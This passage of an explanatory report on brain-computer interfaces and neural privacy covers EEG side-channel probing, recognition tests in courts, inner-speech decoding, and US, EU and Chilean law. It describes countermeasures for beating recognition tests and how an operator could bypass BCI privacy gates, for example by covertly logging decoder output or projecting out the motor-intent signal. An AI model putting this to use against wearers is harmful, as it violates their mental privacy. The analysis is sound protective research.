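The students also cooperated more than a real victim would. They memorised a PIN invented for the experiment, and the researchers told them they would have to enter its first digit afterwards. In the map test, they counted how often their own area appeared. An early attempt to identify people's banks from logos failed because the students recognised all the logos.

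*Subliminal Probing for Private Information via EEG-Based BCI Devices* (2013) describes a follow-up that showed images too briefly for most people to consciously notice. According to Mandal and colleagues, this made familiar faces about 21% easier to guess, as measured by entropy, for 18 of the 27 people tested. Those 18 people may not have known that they had seen anything.

*Side-channel attacks against the human brain* (Lange, Massart and colleagues, 2018) tested real PINs with better equipment. Eight people wearing 32-electrode laboratory caps saw their own PIN and five random codes 150 times each. With a model already trained on a person's responses, the researchers could pick out the real PIN after 5 to 10 showings for the people with the clearest signals and 30 to 40 for those with the weakest. Without one, they needed more than a hundred.

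For one of the eight people, the method never worked reliably, apparently because another code also looked familiar. Models trained on one person usually failed on another, although for five of the remaining seven, a model trained on everyone else worked to some extent. A real attacker would also face 10,000 possible PINs instead of six. Lange and colleagues conclude that stealing PINs this way is not yet a serious threat on a large scale. They are more concerned about questions with few possible answers, such as whether someone recognises one face among several strangers.

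An investigator or an abusive partner might also ask that kind of question. Finding out whether a worker knows a particular union organiser, for example, does not require 10,000 options.

Martinovic and colleagues suggested that headset makers stop giving apps the raw EEG and offer only selected features of it, but warned that this would limit what outside developers could build. Fourteen years later, Mandal and colleagues still recommend much the same thing, along with suspending the EEG stream during phone calls and password entry. These measures would make it harder to use timing to link a response to a particular item, but even summary features can reveal who the wearer is.

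### Accuracy inside and outside the laboratory

Recognition tests with laboratory equipment are much more accurate. Murphy and Rissman report that accuracy often exceeds 90%, though most of the published studies come from one group, led by Peter Rosenfeld at Northwestern University.

In one of the more realistic studies, Meixner and Rosenfeld had volunteers wear a small camera for four hours of an ordinary day, then recorded their EEG the next day while they saw a series of words. For 12 of them, some words described things they had done, such as visiting a grocery store. The other 12 saw only words unrelated to their day. The EEG separated the two groups perfectly, which is impressive because nobody had asked the volunteers to memorize anything. But a test with a 22% false-positive rate would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on the 12 people who saw only unrelated words.

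In *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses*, Farwell, Richardson and Richardson (2012) report no errors in 76 tests, some of which concerned real crimes or offered $100,000 to anyone who could beat them. Farwell was affiliated with Brainwave Science, which sells the method, so independent researchers would need to repeat the result before a court could rely on it.

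Real investigations also create false positives that most laboratory studies avoid. In one experiment, some participants were told to steal a ring but did not, and their brain responses were almost indistinguishable from those of people who had committed the mock theft. A real suspect may have learned the details of a crime from the news, a lawyer or police questioning. If five people in an office know what was stolen and one of them is the thief, even a perfect recognition test will flag all five.

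A guilty person can also fail to respond. Someone who was drunk or acted in the dark may never have noticed the details on the examiner's list. Students who "stole" an exam paper were as easy to detect a month later as on the same day, but the paper was what they had set out to take. People remember incidental details less well, and these are often the ones that only the culprit could know.

A negative result is weak evidence of innocence, because the person may have been there but remember something else.

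### Hiding recognition

A suspect can try to defeat the test by making the neutral items meaningful. In the violin example, the thief could silently say their own name whenever "trumpet" or "harp" appears. If this raises the response to both words by 4 microvolts, the average for the neutral words rises by 2 microvolts. The gap is then halved to 2 microvolts, or about 1.3 standard errors, which is too small to be convincing evidence of recognition.

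Wiggling a toe at selected items can have a similar effect. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, an overview of the method, warns that mental tricks may do the most damage because examiners can't detect them.

Rosenfeld's group therefore designed a version called the complex trial protocol. In the older test, people look out for targets at the same time as the probes appear, and the two tasks compete for attention. The newer one separates them, which makes the response to the probes larger. *The effect of mental countermeasures* cites several studies in which this version resisted attempts to beat it, but it isn't immune. When researchers trained people to perform the mental trick at the same moment as the required button press, the test still detected more than 80% of the "guilty" participants, down from over 90%.

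Some people can also suppress the P300 response to a remembered event by trying not to recall it, although this may not work for facts as familiar as their own name. As with language decoders, people can resist only if they know they are being tested. Martinovic and colleagues point out that a suspect in an interrogation can prepare, while someone playing a game does not know that the pictures in it are a test.

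### Police and court use in India

Indian police have used a related EEG test on suspects since the 2000s. In the Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature (BEOS) test, the suspect listens in silence to statements about a crime. Software then looks for signs of "experiential knowledge". To say that someone has this is a much stronger claim than to say they recognize something, because it means that they took part in the events and didn't merely hear about them.

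In 2008, an Indian court relied partly on BEOS when it convicted a woman of poisoning her fiancé. According to Murphy and Rissman, the test statements included "I had an affair with Udit" and "I got arsenic from the shop". The first would be meaningful to the victim's fiancée whether or not she had killed him, and the second to anyone who knew that the police suspected her of buying poison. Within six months, the same laboratory had supplied evidence in two more murder convictions.

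A New York Times report, which ИноСМИ translated into Russian as *Антиутопия близко* (2026), describes the scientific basis for BEOS as very thin. It says hundreds of investigations have used the test, including cases of murder, rape and terrorism. A government-appointed committee criticised the method in 2008. The article also states that no Indian court officially recognises the results, which is hard to reconcile with the 2008 conviction unless it means that no court does so now.

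In 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled against forcing anyone to take a polygraph, an interrogation under drugs or a brain-wave test closely related to BEOS, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). The judges held that compulsion violates the right against self-incrimination, and that the results can't be admitted as evidence on their own. Police may still test people who consent before a magistrate, and some suspects ask for BEOS in the hope of clearing their names.

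Courts elsewhere mostly use brain evidence for other purposes. Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnologies in the Justice System* (2026) describes the growing use of structural MRI in criminal sentencing, for example to show that a defendant has a brain injury. Such a scan may help explain someone's behaviour, but it doesn't show what they know about a crime.

### What the UN Secretary-General asks states to prohibit

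*Human rights in the administration of justice* (A/81/351), a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres dated 27 August 2026, examines the use of neurotechnology in justice systems. A senior UN official presented it to the General Assembly on 15 October. Guterres finds that the spread of these tools from clinics into investigations, courts and prisons carries significant risks as well as possible benefits. He also objects to treating brain signals as direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026).

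Inside BCI lists the main practices that he asks states to prohibit:

- **Coercive use in the justice system.** This covers brain-based lie detection, attempts to predict behaviour, altering brain activity, and decoders that claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories. It also covers arbitrary or unlawful monitoring.
- **Use for torture, ill-treatment or social control.**
- **Tainted evidence.** Courts should exclude brain data that someone obtained through torture or ill-treatment, or by violating freedom of thought and opinion.

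The mention of memories matters because the inventors of BEOS insist it isn't lie detection. If only lie detection were banned, they could argue that police may still force suspects to take a recognition test.

Guterres would allow some uses if the person has an independent lawyer and gives informed, explicit and revocable consent. He wants courts to examine that consent very closely, because a suspect in custody is under pressure even if nobody threatens them. If most suspects agree to a test, refusing may look like an admission of guilt. Independent scientists should also check that the method is valid for the people and circumstances in question before a court admits the results. It would probably be hard to show this for BEOS, or for a P300 test if the suspect had already heard the details of the crime.

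The recommendations also apply to consumer devices. Guterres warns that governments could obtain recordings from gaming and wellness headsets, or lawyers could introduce them in court, without recognising how sensitive they are. An ordinary EEG recording is of limited use for a recognition test unless someone knows what the wearer saw or heard and exactly when. A game or video app may log this information, so an investigator with both the recording and the log could look for a response to a particular face long after the wearer had forgotten seeing it.

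Guterres therefore asks states to give brain data the highest level of legal protection and to limit its collection, sale and reuse. His recommendations are not binding and have no deadline.

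## Safeguards that check whether a person means to communicate

A recognition test relies on a response that the person never chose to give. Some researchers think a decoder should be allowed to output words only if the user meant to communicate them, regardless of whether the user thought of the words or read them on a page.

In *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023) divide inner speech by whether the person means to communicate it. They call silent speech meant for others imagined speech, and private speech internal speech. A decoder for someone who can't move has to detect the words meant for others and ignore the rest. This lets patients say something of their own, which they couldn't do if the decoder were limited to what they see or hear.

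### Why motor signals seemed safe

The brain turns an idea into speech in stages. Sankaran and Chiong compare the first stage, in which a network spread across the cortex represents concepts, with the last, in which a patch of motor cortex sends commands to the tongue, lips, jaw and larynx. For someone who speaks English and Chinese, the concept of a woman is much the same in both languages, but the mouth movements for the word differ.

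Sankaran and Chiong argue that motor signals are better evidence of intent than semantic signals, because most studies find strong articulatory activity only when a person deliberately tries to speak. Concepts are also active while someone watches a film, listens to a friend or thinks privately. A semantic decoder trained on intended speech might therefore work on private thought too, much as fMRI decoders trained on stories worked on imagined ones. Sankaran and Chiong argue that nothing known about semantic signals marks them as meant for anyone else, though they don't claim that these signals are always private.

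In 2023, Sankaran and colleagues called it "highly unlikely" that private inner speech would activate the brain's programs for articulation. A 2025 study of four people with implants gave reasons to doubt this.

### Inner speech in the motor cortex

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four participants in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. Two of them, T12 and T15, had supplied the attempted speech used in the Brain-to-Text benchmarks. Of the other two, T16 had lost most of her speech to a stroke, and T17 has ALS, depends on a ventilator and can move only his eyes.

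The participants attempted, imagined, heard or silently read seven short words. In three participants, activity in one area of the motor cortex distinguished the words above chance in every condition. T17's results were less consistent. A simple classifier identified 72.6% of the words from T12's inner speech, compared with 97.9% when she tried to say them aloud and 14.3% expected from guessing. For T16, it identified more of the words she heard (92.1%) than of those she attempted (80.0%).

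The neural pattern for a given word was similar whether the person attempted, imagined or heard it. The pattern for inner speech looked like a weaker version of the one for attempted speech, about half the size in participant T12.

Kunz and colleagues then decoded whole sentences in real time as T12, T15 and T16 silently said sentences shown on a screen. The decoders had trained on up to an hour of inner speech plus older recordings of attempted speech. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 24%, 14% and 33%. With 125,000 words, the rates for T15 and T16 ranged from 26% to 54% over three sessions of 15 to 29 sentences each. These rates are far higher than T15's for attempted speech, but the participants preferred inner speech because it took less effort.

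The researchers also found that decoders trained only on attempted speech decoded inner speech above chance in all three people. A company can therefore build a device with some ability to decode inner speech without ever recording any. "Above chance" here means only that the output matched the right sentences better than shuffled ones. T12's decoder produced many extra and repeated words.

All of these sentences were cued. To look for inner speech that T12 had not been asked to produce, the researchers gave her a memory task. She saw three arrows, waited, and then moved a joystick in those directions. During the wait, the researchers could decode the direction of each arrow from her speech motor cortex with above-chance accuracy. They could not do this when she had only one arrow to remember or had to reproduce a line drawing instead. Decoding improved when they told her to memorise the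 arrows as words rather than as a picture. She had probably been repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. The effect was weaker in T16.

T15 and T16 also counted shapes of one colour in a crowded grid, without being told how to count. The researchers restricted the language model to number words and made it ignore the usual order of numbers. The decoded numbers still rose during each trial, by 0.48 per position for T15 and 0.33 for T16. A perfect transcript of someone counting would rise by 1. With the ordinary language model, the decoder produced an average of only 0.45 number words per trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16, although each grid held at least ten shapes to count.

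Finally, participants T15 and T16 responded to verbal prompts, such as one to think of a favourite film quote. The decoder produced an average of 22.3 words for T15 and 9.3 for T16, compared with 5.8 and 4.6 when they were asked to clear their minds. Kunz and colleagues recovered no complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. Most of the output was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers withheld the text, partly to protect the participants' privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it reflected real thoughts.

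An implant in the motor cortex can pick up deliberate silent speech and some verbal habits, such as counting. No one knows whether it could ever transcribe an unprompted inner monologue, and much thinking may not take the form of sentences.

### The motor-intent signal

If inner speech were only a weaker version of attempted speech, a decoder could tell them apart only by the strength of the neural activity. This would be unreliable, because loud inner speech might resemble a weak attempt to speak. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* links louder inner speech to more activity in those areas.

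Kunz and colleagues found a more useful difference. They mixed attempted and inner speech at random within the same recording block, because neurons' firing rates drift over time and could otherwise create a false difference between the two. They then averaged the activity for all seven words in each condition. If $c_{\text{att}}$ is the average for attempted speech and $c_{\text{inner}}$ the average for inner speech, the motor-intent direction is

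$$v = \frac{c_{\text{att}} - c_{\text{inner}}}{\lVert c_{\text{att}} - c_{\text{inner}} \rVert}$$

For any new recording $x$, the product $x \cdot v$ measures how far the activity lies in the direction $v$. The shift between the two conditions was about as large as the differences between words, and in T15 it was larger. The shift also appeared in T17, even though nobody watching him could tell an attempt to speak from a silent thought.

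In a simplified example, each recording consists of two numbers, one for the word and one for motor intent. Attempting to say "ban" gives (4, 5), and thinking it gives (2, 1). A gate that opens when the second number exceeds 3 will pass the attempt and block the thought. The real recordings had 128 numbers for each group of electrodes.

Someone who uses an inner-speech decoder to talk to a friend wants to communicate but isn't trying to move their mouth, so a gate that requires motor intent would block what they want to say. Checking for motor intent can protect users of attempted-speech devices, but inner-speech devices need another way to tell a message from a private thought.

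### Training the decoder to treat inner speech as silence

For attempted-speech devices, Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder to ignore inner speech. A standard decoder learns from attempted sentences labelled with their speech sounds. They added recordings of inner speech labelled only as silence. The retrained decoder kept its accuracy on attempted speech and almost stopped responding to inner speech. The test was strict in that detecting even a single speech sound during an inner-speech trial counted as a failure.

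The test was also small, with 30 sentences per person from a 50-word vocabulary, and the researchers ran the decoder on stored recordings, not live. Attempted and inner speech came from separate blocks, so the decoder was never tested on a person who stopped halfway through a sentence to think. Kunz and colleagues say the method still needs testing in real time. They also note that an earlier study of T15's device showed high specificity without such training, so the problem may be mild for some users.

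Hearing someone else speak, like inner speech, can set off a decoder by accident. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, recorded brain activity from five people who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for epilepsy treatment. They trained a decoder on syllables that each person said aloud, then ran it while the same person watched and heard someone else say them. On average, it misclassified 36.6% of the heard syllables as the person's own speech, with individual rates from 4% to 93%. Correcting for changes in the signal between recordings reduced the average to 21.1%.

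If a decoder treats speech the user hears as the user's own, it could attribute a line from the television to them. This error looks avoidable, since a classifier trained on speaking, hearing and resting told the three apart 91.7% of the time, compared with about 68% by chance. Schippers and colleagues suggest passing a signal to the decoder only after a separate step has classified it as the user's own speech. Their volunteers could all speak normally, though, so the results may differ in people with paralysis.

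### Unlocking the decoder with a silent keyword

For inner-speech devices, Kunz and colleagues tried a safeguard like a smart speaker's wake word. The decoder showed nothing until it detected "chitty chitty bang bang", a phrase that people rarely think by accident.

T12 tested the keyword lock live on 40 sentences, each once with the keyword in front and once without. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%). Once unlocked, it got 43% of the words wrong, even with a 50-word vocabulary.

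One mistake in 80 is encouraging, but it says little about a whole day. Only 40 trials tested whether the device stayed locked. Even if it did so in all 40, the true rate of false unlocking could be as high as about 7%, because a device with that rate would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score:

$$(1 - 0.072)^{40} \approx 0.05$$

Small error rates add up for someone who wears a decoder all day. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that T15 communicated 183,060 sentences, or about 410 for each day he used his device. Suppose a similar user silently says ten private sentences for every intended one. If a safeguard failed to block 1.25% of the private sentences, the device would show about 50 of them a day.

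T12 was also following cues rather than daydreaming, reading or arguing with someone in her head, any of which might produce false alarms at a different rate. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* describes the phrase as a way to start or stop transcription, but the published test covered only starting. A user who unlocks the device to ask for a drink needs an equally reliable way to lock it again.

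### Why Sankaran and Chiong reject a simple rule

If motor signals carry intent more reliably, regulators or funders might support motor decoding but not semantic decoding. Sankaran and Chiong reject this approach for two reasons.

Some patients would not benefit from a decoder limited to motor signals. A stroke can destroy the speech motor cortex, and some forms of ALS and of primary progressive aphasia, a disease that gradually takes away language, also damage it. These people may not produce motor signals strong enough to decode, so restoring their speech will probably require signals from earlier stages, when the brain forms concepts or words. A ban on semantic decoding would protect everyone's privacy, but it could keep these patients from regaining speech.

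The other reason is that motor decoding shouldn't be trusted in every case. Sankaran and Chiong accept that most studies find weak motor activity when people aren't trying to speak, but that a recent one decoded inner speech from it. They suggest that the studies may disagree partly because their electrodes sampled different neurons. If so, a device could leak inner speech in one person but not in another, depending on where the surgeon placed the electrodes.

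They would rather judge each decoder by whether its signals show communicative intent, and they propose three questions for anyone reading about a new one:

- Which part of the brain did the signals come from?
- Did the researchers test whether a decoder trained on intended speech also works on unintended speech, or show in some other way that users meant to communicate the output?
- Did people with speech disabilities help to design the system and decide how to measure its success?

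The question about unintended speech is the most useful for privacy because researchers can answer it with an experiment. Kunz and colleagues ran one and found that attempted-speech decoders partly work on inner speech.

Sankaran and Chiong admit that communicative intent is still a "hazy notion". In a slip of the tongue, a speaker means to say something but not the word that comes out. People also start sentences without knowing how they will end. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes control over whether the device outputs anything, which a gate can provide, from control over how the message unfolds. A user may intend to speak without intending the sentence that the language model completes.

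If users could read a draft before the device speaks it, they would catch many of these errors, but the conversation would be slower. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest that users could choose fast, loosely controlled speech while getting dressed and slower, carefully checked speech when consenting to an operation.

### How someone could remove the gate

These gates are designed to prevent accidents, and they rely on the cooperation of whoever runs the device. Someone who controls the software or can copy the raw signal can get around all of them.

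The keyword safeguard is the easiest to bypass. In the version Kunz and colleagues tested, software suppressed output until the language model detected the keyword phrase. The decoder therefore had to process everything T12 silently said, even while locked. Deleting the check would unlock the device permanently. Secretly logging the decoder's output before the check would be worse, because the screen would stay blank and the user would think the device was locked.

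Silence training is harder to undo because the network has learned not to respond to inner speech. But it requires recordings of the user's inner speech. Kunz and colleagues chose the sentences that participants said silently, so they knew the words in each recording. Anyone with the recordings and those words could replace the "silence" labels with the speech sounds and train an inner-speech decoder. Kunz and colleagues used inner-speech recordings for both silence training and decoding, in legitimate research. A developer could delete the recordings after training, but an attacker with the raw signal could still try an ordinary decoder trained on attempted speech.

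A gate based on motor intent has the same weakness. Kunz and colleagues removed the motor-intent signal from their recordings with one subtraction:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

In the toy example, this turns (4, 5) and (2, 1) into (4, 0) and (2, 0). The gate can no longer use the second number, but the first still identifies the word. After the same step on the real data, classifiers confused attempted with inner speech more often but identified the words about as well as before. The researchers removed the signal to check what it represented, but an attacker could also remove it and still identify words almost as well.

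None of these safeguards can detect coercion. If a guard orders a prisoner to think the keyword that unlocks the decoder, or to try to answer aloud, the prisoner's brain activity will show a real intention to speak.

Alexander Huth, one of the researchers behind the UT Austin decoder, told Scientific American that he isn't worried about misuse for now, citing the integrity of the groups developing speech implants. That is reasonable while a few university teams run every device under clinical trial rules. It is less reassuring once companies sell the devices, since a company can change owners or push a software update. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues also list hacking and remote programming by doctors as ways users could lose control.

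### What user control would require

A gate can resist tampering only if it acts before anyone can copy the signal. In the system used by Kunz and colleagues, a cable carries the signals from a connector on the participant's head to computers, so anyone with access to those computers can record all the signals. An implant could instead detect attempted speech on its own chip and transmit nothing the rest of the time. An attacker would then have to change the implant's software, and the implant could reject any version without an approved signature.

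Sealing the gate would make the device harder to maintain. T15's decoder recalibrates continuously in the background to follow slow changes in his neurons. A sealed gate would have to adapt in the same way without sending out raw recordings, or it would gradually miss more real attempts to speak.

Users also need a switch that doesn't depend on the speech decoder. Because they can't physically turn off electrodes in their brains, Sankaran and colleagues propose a separate signal that stops the flow of neural data. An attempted hand movement could work, because the same implant can detect it and its neural signal looks very different from that of speech. People who can still control their eye movements could use those instead, though ALS can eventually take away that control too.

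T15's device already gives him some of this control. He can turn on a "privacy mode" when he doesn't want the system to record data, and Card and colleagues could not analyse those periods. This prevents later use of data from those periods, which neither the keyword nor silence training does. He still has to trust the software to stop recording. Unplugging the cable would be more certain, but he depends on his care partners to connect and disconnect the equipment, and he has used it for up to 19 hours at a stretch.

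*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a survey of speech implants, recommends letting users set separate permissions for attempted and inner speech, for text and audio output, for the device's memory of conversations, and for cloud processing. Users should be able to revise these choices as the technology changes. Someone might accept inner-speech decoding for an hour with their partner and forbid it for the rest of the day. To enforce that choice, the permission has to control what the device processes and stores as well as what it displays.

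Giving users more control usually means more work for them. *Distributed cortico-subcortical networks enable robust speech state detection from sparse intracranial recordings* notes that many of the best systems require people to signal the start and end of each utterance, which is tiring and interrupts conversation. Automatic detection avoids this and can be accurate. Sankaran and colleagues cite a system that detected 98% of attempts to say a word. But that figure doesn't measure how often the system activates when the user isn't trying to speak, which matters more for privacy.

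Since 2025, developers have recommended these safeguards more often than they have tested them. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) calls for "go" signals and robust "off" states, and names unauthorised decoding as a risk. Boccato and colleagues leave adjustable confidence thresholds to future work. Card and colleagues have shown that someone can use a speech decoder at home nearly every day for 19 months, and such everyday use would be a good setting for a proper test. Volunteers could spend whole days talking, listening, reading and thinking with the gate on, and mark any output produced against their will. A separate team could then try to recover inner speech from the data the device had stored or transmitted.

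Such a test should also count how often the gate stayed shut when the user needed it open. A person who can communicate only through the device can't call for help if the gate fails to recognise the keyword. Designers could add an emergency override for carers, but anyone who learned how to use it could also turn the gate off.

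## Laws and rules on collecting and using brain data

Technical safeguards do little against whoever controls the device. A law can penalize employers that require headsets and makers that upload recordings, and it can give wearers a right to refuse, but it can't physically prevent these practices. Laws offer less protection from governments, which can exempt themselves.

One example shows how differently the existing laws work. Suppose a haulage company requires its drivers to wear an EEG headset that estimates how tired they are. The headset decodes no language. It does all the processing itself, deletes the EEG and sends the manager only a fatigue score, so neither the company nor the headset's maker receives a brain recording. But drivers will lose their jobs if they refuse to wear it, and may lose them if their scores are poor.

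### Consent

Most US states that regulate brain data have added it to the sensitive categories in an existing privacy law. Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have enacted rules on neural data, according to *Your Brain, Their Rules*, a guide the law firm Cooley published in February 2026.

Cooley's *Unlocking Neural Privacy* (2025) lists what rules on neural data may require of companies. Before collecting the data, a company must get clear, informed and freely given consent, without "dark patterns" (designs that steer people into agreeing). It must name anyone it sells the data to. It must ask for consent again if a customer has had no contact with it for 24 months, unless customers can change their choices at any time. It must delete or de-identify the data when it no longer needs them or when the customer withdraws consent.

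These duties would help people whose recordings a company might otherwise keep for years, but they do less to limit what a device records once someone has agreed to use it. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, in *Mental privacy*, give the example of a person who consents to a meditation headset in the morning. The same consent lets the device keep logging signs of anxiety or inattention later in the day, and the wearer often has no practical way to inspect or delete this data.

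Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect "cerebral activity and the information drawn from it", and in 2023 the Supreme Court applied the amendment to Emotiv, a US company that sells EEG headsets. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, objected to the company keeping his recordings. Emotiv answered that it had anonymised them and could use them for research. The court held that research required his separate, express consent. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste report that the court unanimously ordered the company to delete his data.

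Girardi knew who had his recordings and could take the company to court. The driver has no recordings for anyone to delete.

The driver's consent would also mean little, because refusing would cost them the job. In *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of California's workplace bill, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argue that nobody should have to trade privacy for employment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) likewise discourages relying on consent where one side clearly has more power. Colorado's and Connecticut's privacy laws don't protect people acting as employees, though California's does.

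### What counts as neural data

The definition of neural data varies by jurisdiction, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), while Colorado's and California's also cover the peripheral nerves in the rest of the body.

An EEG headset falls under either definition, but a wristband that reads muscle signals may not. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste would include such wristbands, because muscle fibres closely follow the activity of motor neurons in the spinal cord.

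Colorado's law, as enacted in 2024, protects neural data only if a company uses or intends to use them to identify someone. It might therefore not cover a company that uses data from a headset only to estimate the wearer's mood, even though EEG can identify people quite well.

Montana extended a genetic privacy law, rather than a consumer privacy law, to cover brain data. *Neurotechnology Privacy*, a guide from the privacy software vendor TrustArc, notes that this limits which organisations have to comply.

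The treatment of inferred data matters more for the driver. California's law excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, such as a brain state inferred from someone's typing. It doesn't expressly mention conclusions drawn from EEG, but a fatigue score based on EEG is arguably still information generated by measuring the nervous system. Chile's wording covers the score more clearly, since the score is plainly information drawn from brain activity.

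A law that protected the recording but not the score would be nearly useless against this headset, because the employer receives only the score.

### Limits on purpose

A purpose limit restricts what an organisation may do with data it obtained lawfully. A haulage company could use a driver's high fatigue score to tell them to take a break, for example, but not to decide who gets promoted. A purpose limit suits profiling better than consent does, because nobody can give informed consent to an inference that researchers haven't yet discovered.

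The GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste think the GDPR protects neural data more strongly than the law does in many other places. But the GDPR doesn't mention neurotechnology, lawyers disagree about how it applies, and its rules on purpose and consent may need adjusting.

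Limits on what brain data can be used for are hard to enforce. A driver passed over for promotion can't easily show that a manager looked at a year of fatigue scores before deciding. A rule requiring the company to delete each score at the end of the shift would be easier to check and would leave no history to analyse.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can instead act against unfair or deceptive practices, including in how companies collect, use and share neural data. The FTC has to argue case by case that a practice is unfair or deceptive, and it can't directly regulate medical devices.

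The FTC's power to act against deception strengthens local processing as a safeguard. If a company advertises that brain data never leave the headset and then uploads them, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deceptive. It would have a much weaker basis for acting if the company had promised nothing.

The Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, is a federal bill introduced in late 2025, according to *Beyond Classification*, an article by the law firm Deeth Williams Wall. *When Thought Becomes Data*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, reports that the bill would require the FTC to consult other agencies, companies, academics and civil liberties groups, then publish a report within a year of the bill becoming law. The White House science office would write guidance on how federal agencies may collect and process neural data. That guidance could greatly affect government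 monitoring, but the FTC's report would not stop the haulage company from collecting neural data.

Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, reports that experts expect Congress to pass no data privacy law in 2026 because of the midterm elections and other priorities. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a state ban on selling and sharing location, biometric and other sensitive information, calling it "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

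Cooley found that most of the neural data bills proposed in early 2026 left enforcement to state attorneys general, who have many other priorities. Bills in Illinois and Vermont would let individuals sue.

### California's ban on neural monitoring at work

Newsom did sign AB 1883, a law about headsets like the driver's, on 30 September 2026. It was one of seven AI bills backed by labor unions that became law that day, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

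The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using workplace surveillance tools that use artificial intelligence to collect neural data, or to recognise or predict a person's emotional state. "Employer" includes government bodies and public universities as well as companies. The text defines neural data as information "generated by measuring the activity of an employee's central or peripheral nervous system" and not inferred from non-neural information.

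The headset seems to meet every part of this description. It gathers data about employees, and its fatigue classifier fits the law's broad definition of artificial intelligence. The ban applies to using a tool that collects neural data, and the headset collects EEG, though the company might argue that it collects only a score because the headset then deletes the EEG. The law's text contains no exemption for local processing. The score may also count as neural data.

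The difficulty is a clause about safety. It allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Lawyers can read this in two ways:

- **The condition applies to everything.** An employer may use a tool for safety or any other purpose, as long as it isn't one of the banned kinds. The headset would be illegal. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026), a law firm's note, reads the clause this way.
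- **Safety is a separate exception.** An employer may use even a banned kind of tool if the purpose is safety. The headset would probably be legal, since keeping tired drivers off the road is an obvious safety purpose. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that the law would permit such tools to ensure safety.

The wording somewhat supports a separate exception for safety. Tools outside the ban are already allowed for any purpose, so the mention of safety would add nothing if it covered only those tools. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless.

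The bill's history, however, is some evidence against a safety exception for employers, though not decisive. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), a record of the amendments, shows that an earlier version exempted any tool "to the extent that its use is to ensure safety", but legislators later removed that exemption. They may have wanted employers to have no safety exception, or they may have meant the present clause to replace the earlier one.

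The answer matters because employers will mostly justify neural monitoring on safety grounds. If safety is a separate exception, the law would still stop an office from measuring how focused its staff are, but would allow most of the fatigue monitoring that companies can already buy equipment for.

The penalty is at most $500 for each violation. Barnes & Thornburg note that the total could grow quickly if officials count violations by employee or by use. For 200 drivers who each work 250 shifts a year, the maximum would be $100,000 if officials counted one violation per driver and $25 million if they counted one for each shift a driver worked.

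Drivers may not be able to sue under the law themselves. The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, but the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, says in its *Bill Tracker* that Senate amendments removed employees' right to sue. The final text still lists employees among those who "may recover a penalty", but does not specify how.

The law defines an employee as someone an employer employs, which seems to exclude job applicants. It also exempts work on aircraft development, defence, space and national security where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law or contract.

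An employer could get around the law more cheaply by replacing the headset with a camera that measures how often drivers' eyelids close. The manager could receive much the same score. A camera collects no neural data, and fatigue probably isn't an emotional state, so the ban would not apply.

### European and international rules

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies whichever sensor collects the data, so an employer can't avoid it by switching from EEG to a camera.

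But the Act's introductory notes distinguish emotions, such as anger or sadness, from physical states, such as pain or fatigue. Under these notes, the definition of emotion recognition excludes, for example, systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots and drivers. The ban therefore doesn't cover the driver's headset, but it would cover one that reported frustration, unless the employer had a medical or safety reason.

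The GDPR still applies to the score. The company would need a lawful basis other than consent and would have to show that it needs the data for that purpose. A regulator might reasonably ask why shorter shifts wouldn't prevent as many accidents.

UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It covers neural data and other data that could be used to infer mental states, such as eye movements. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them, and calls for explicit consent and transparency at work. It isn't binding, so employees can't enforce it against an employer.

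| Rule | What it covers | Conclusions drawn from brain signals | Does it protect the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's privacy law | Brain and peripheral nerves, if used for identification | Not separately mentioned | No, because it excludes employees |
| Connecticut's privacy law | Brain and spinal cord only | Not separately mentioned | No, because it excludes employees |
| California's privacy law | Brain and peripheral nerves | Probably covered | Partly, with rights over the data but no right to refuse the headset |
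| California's AB 1883 | Brain and peripheral nerves, at work | Probably covered | Yes, unless safety is a separate exception |
| Chile's constitution | Brain activity | Covered | Possibly, if the driver goes to court |
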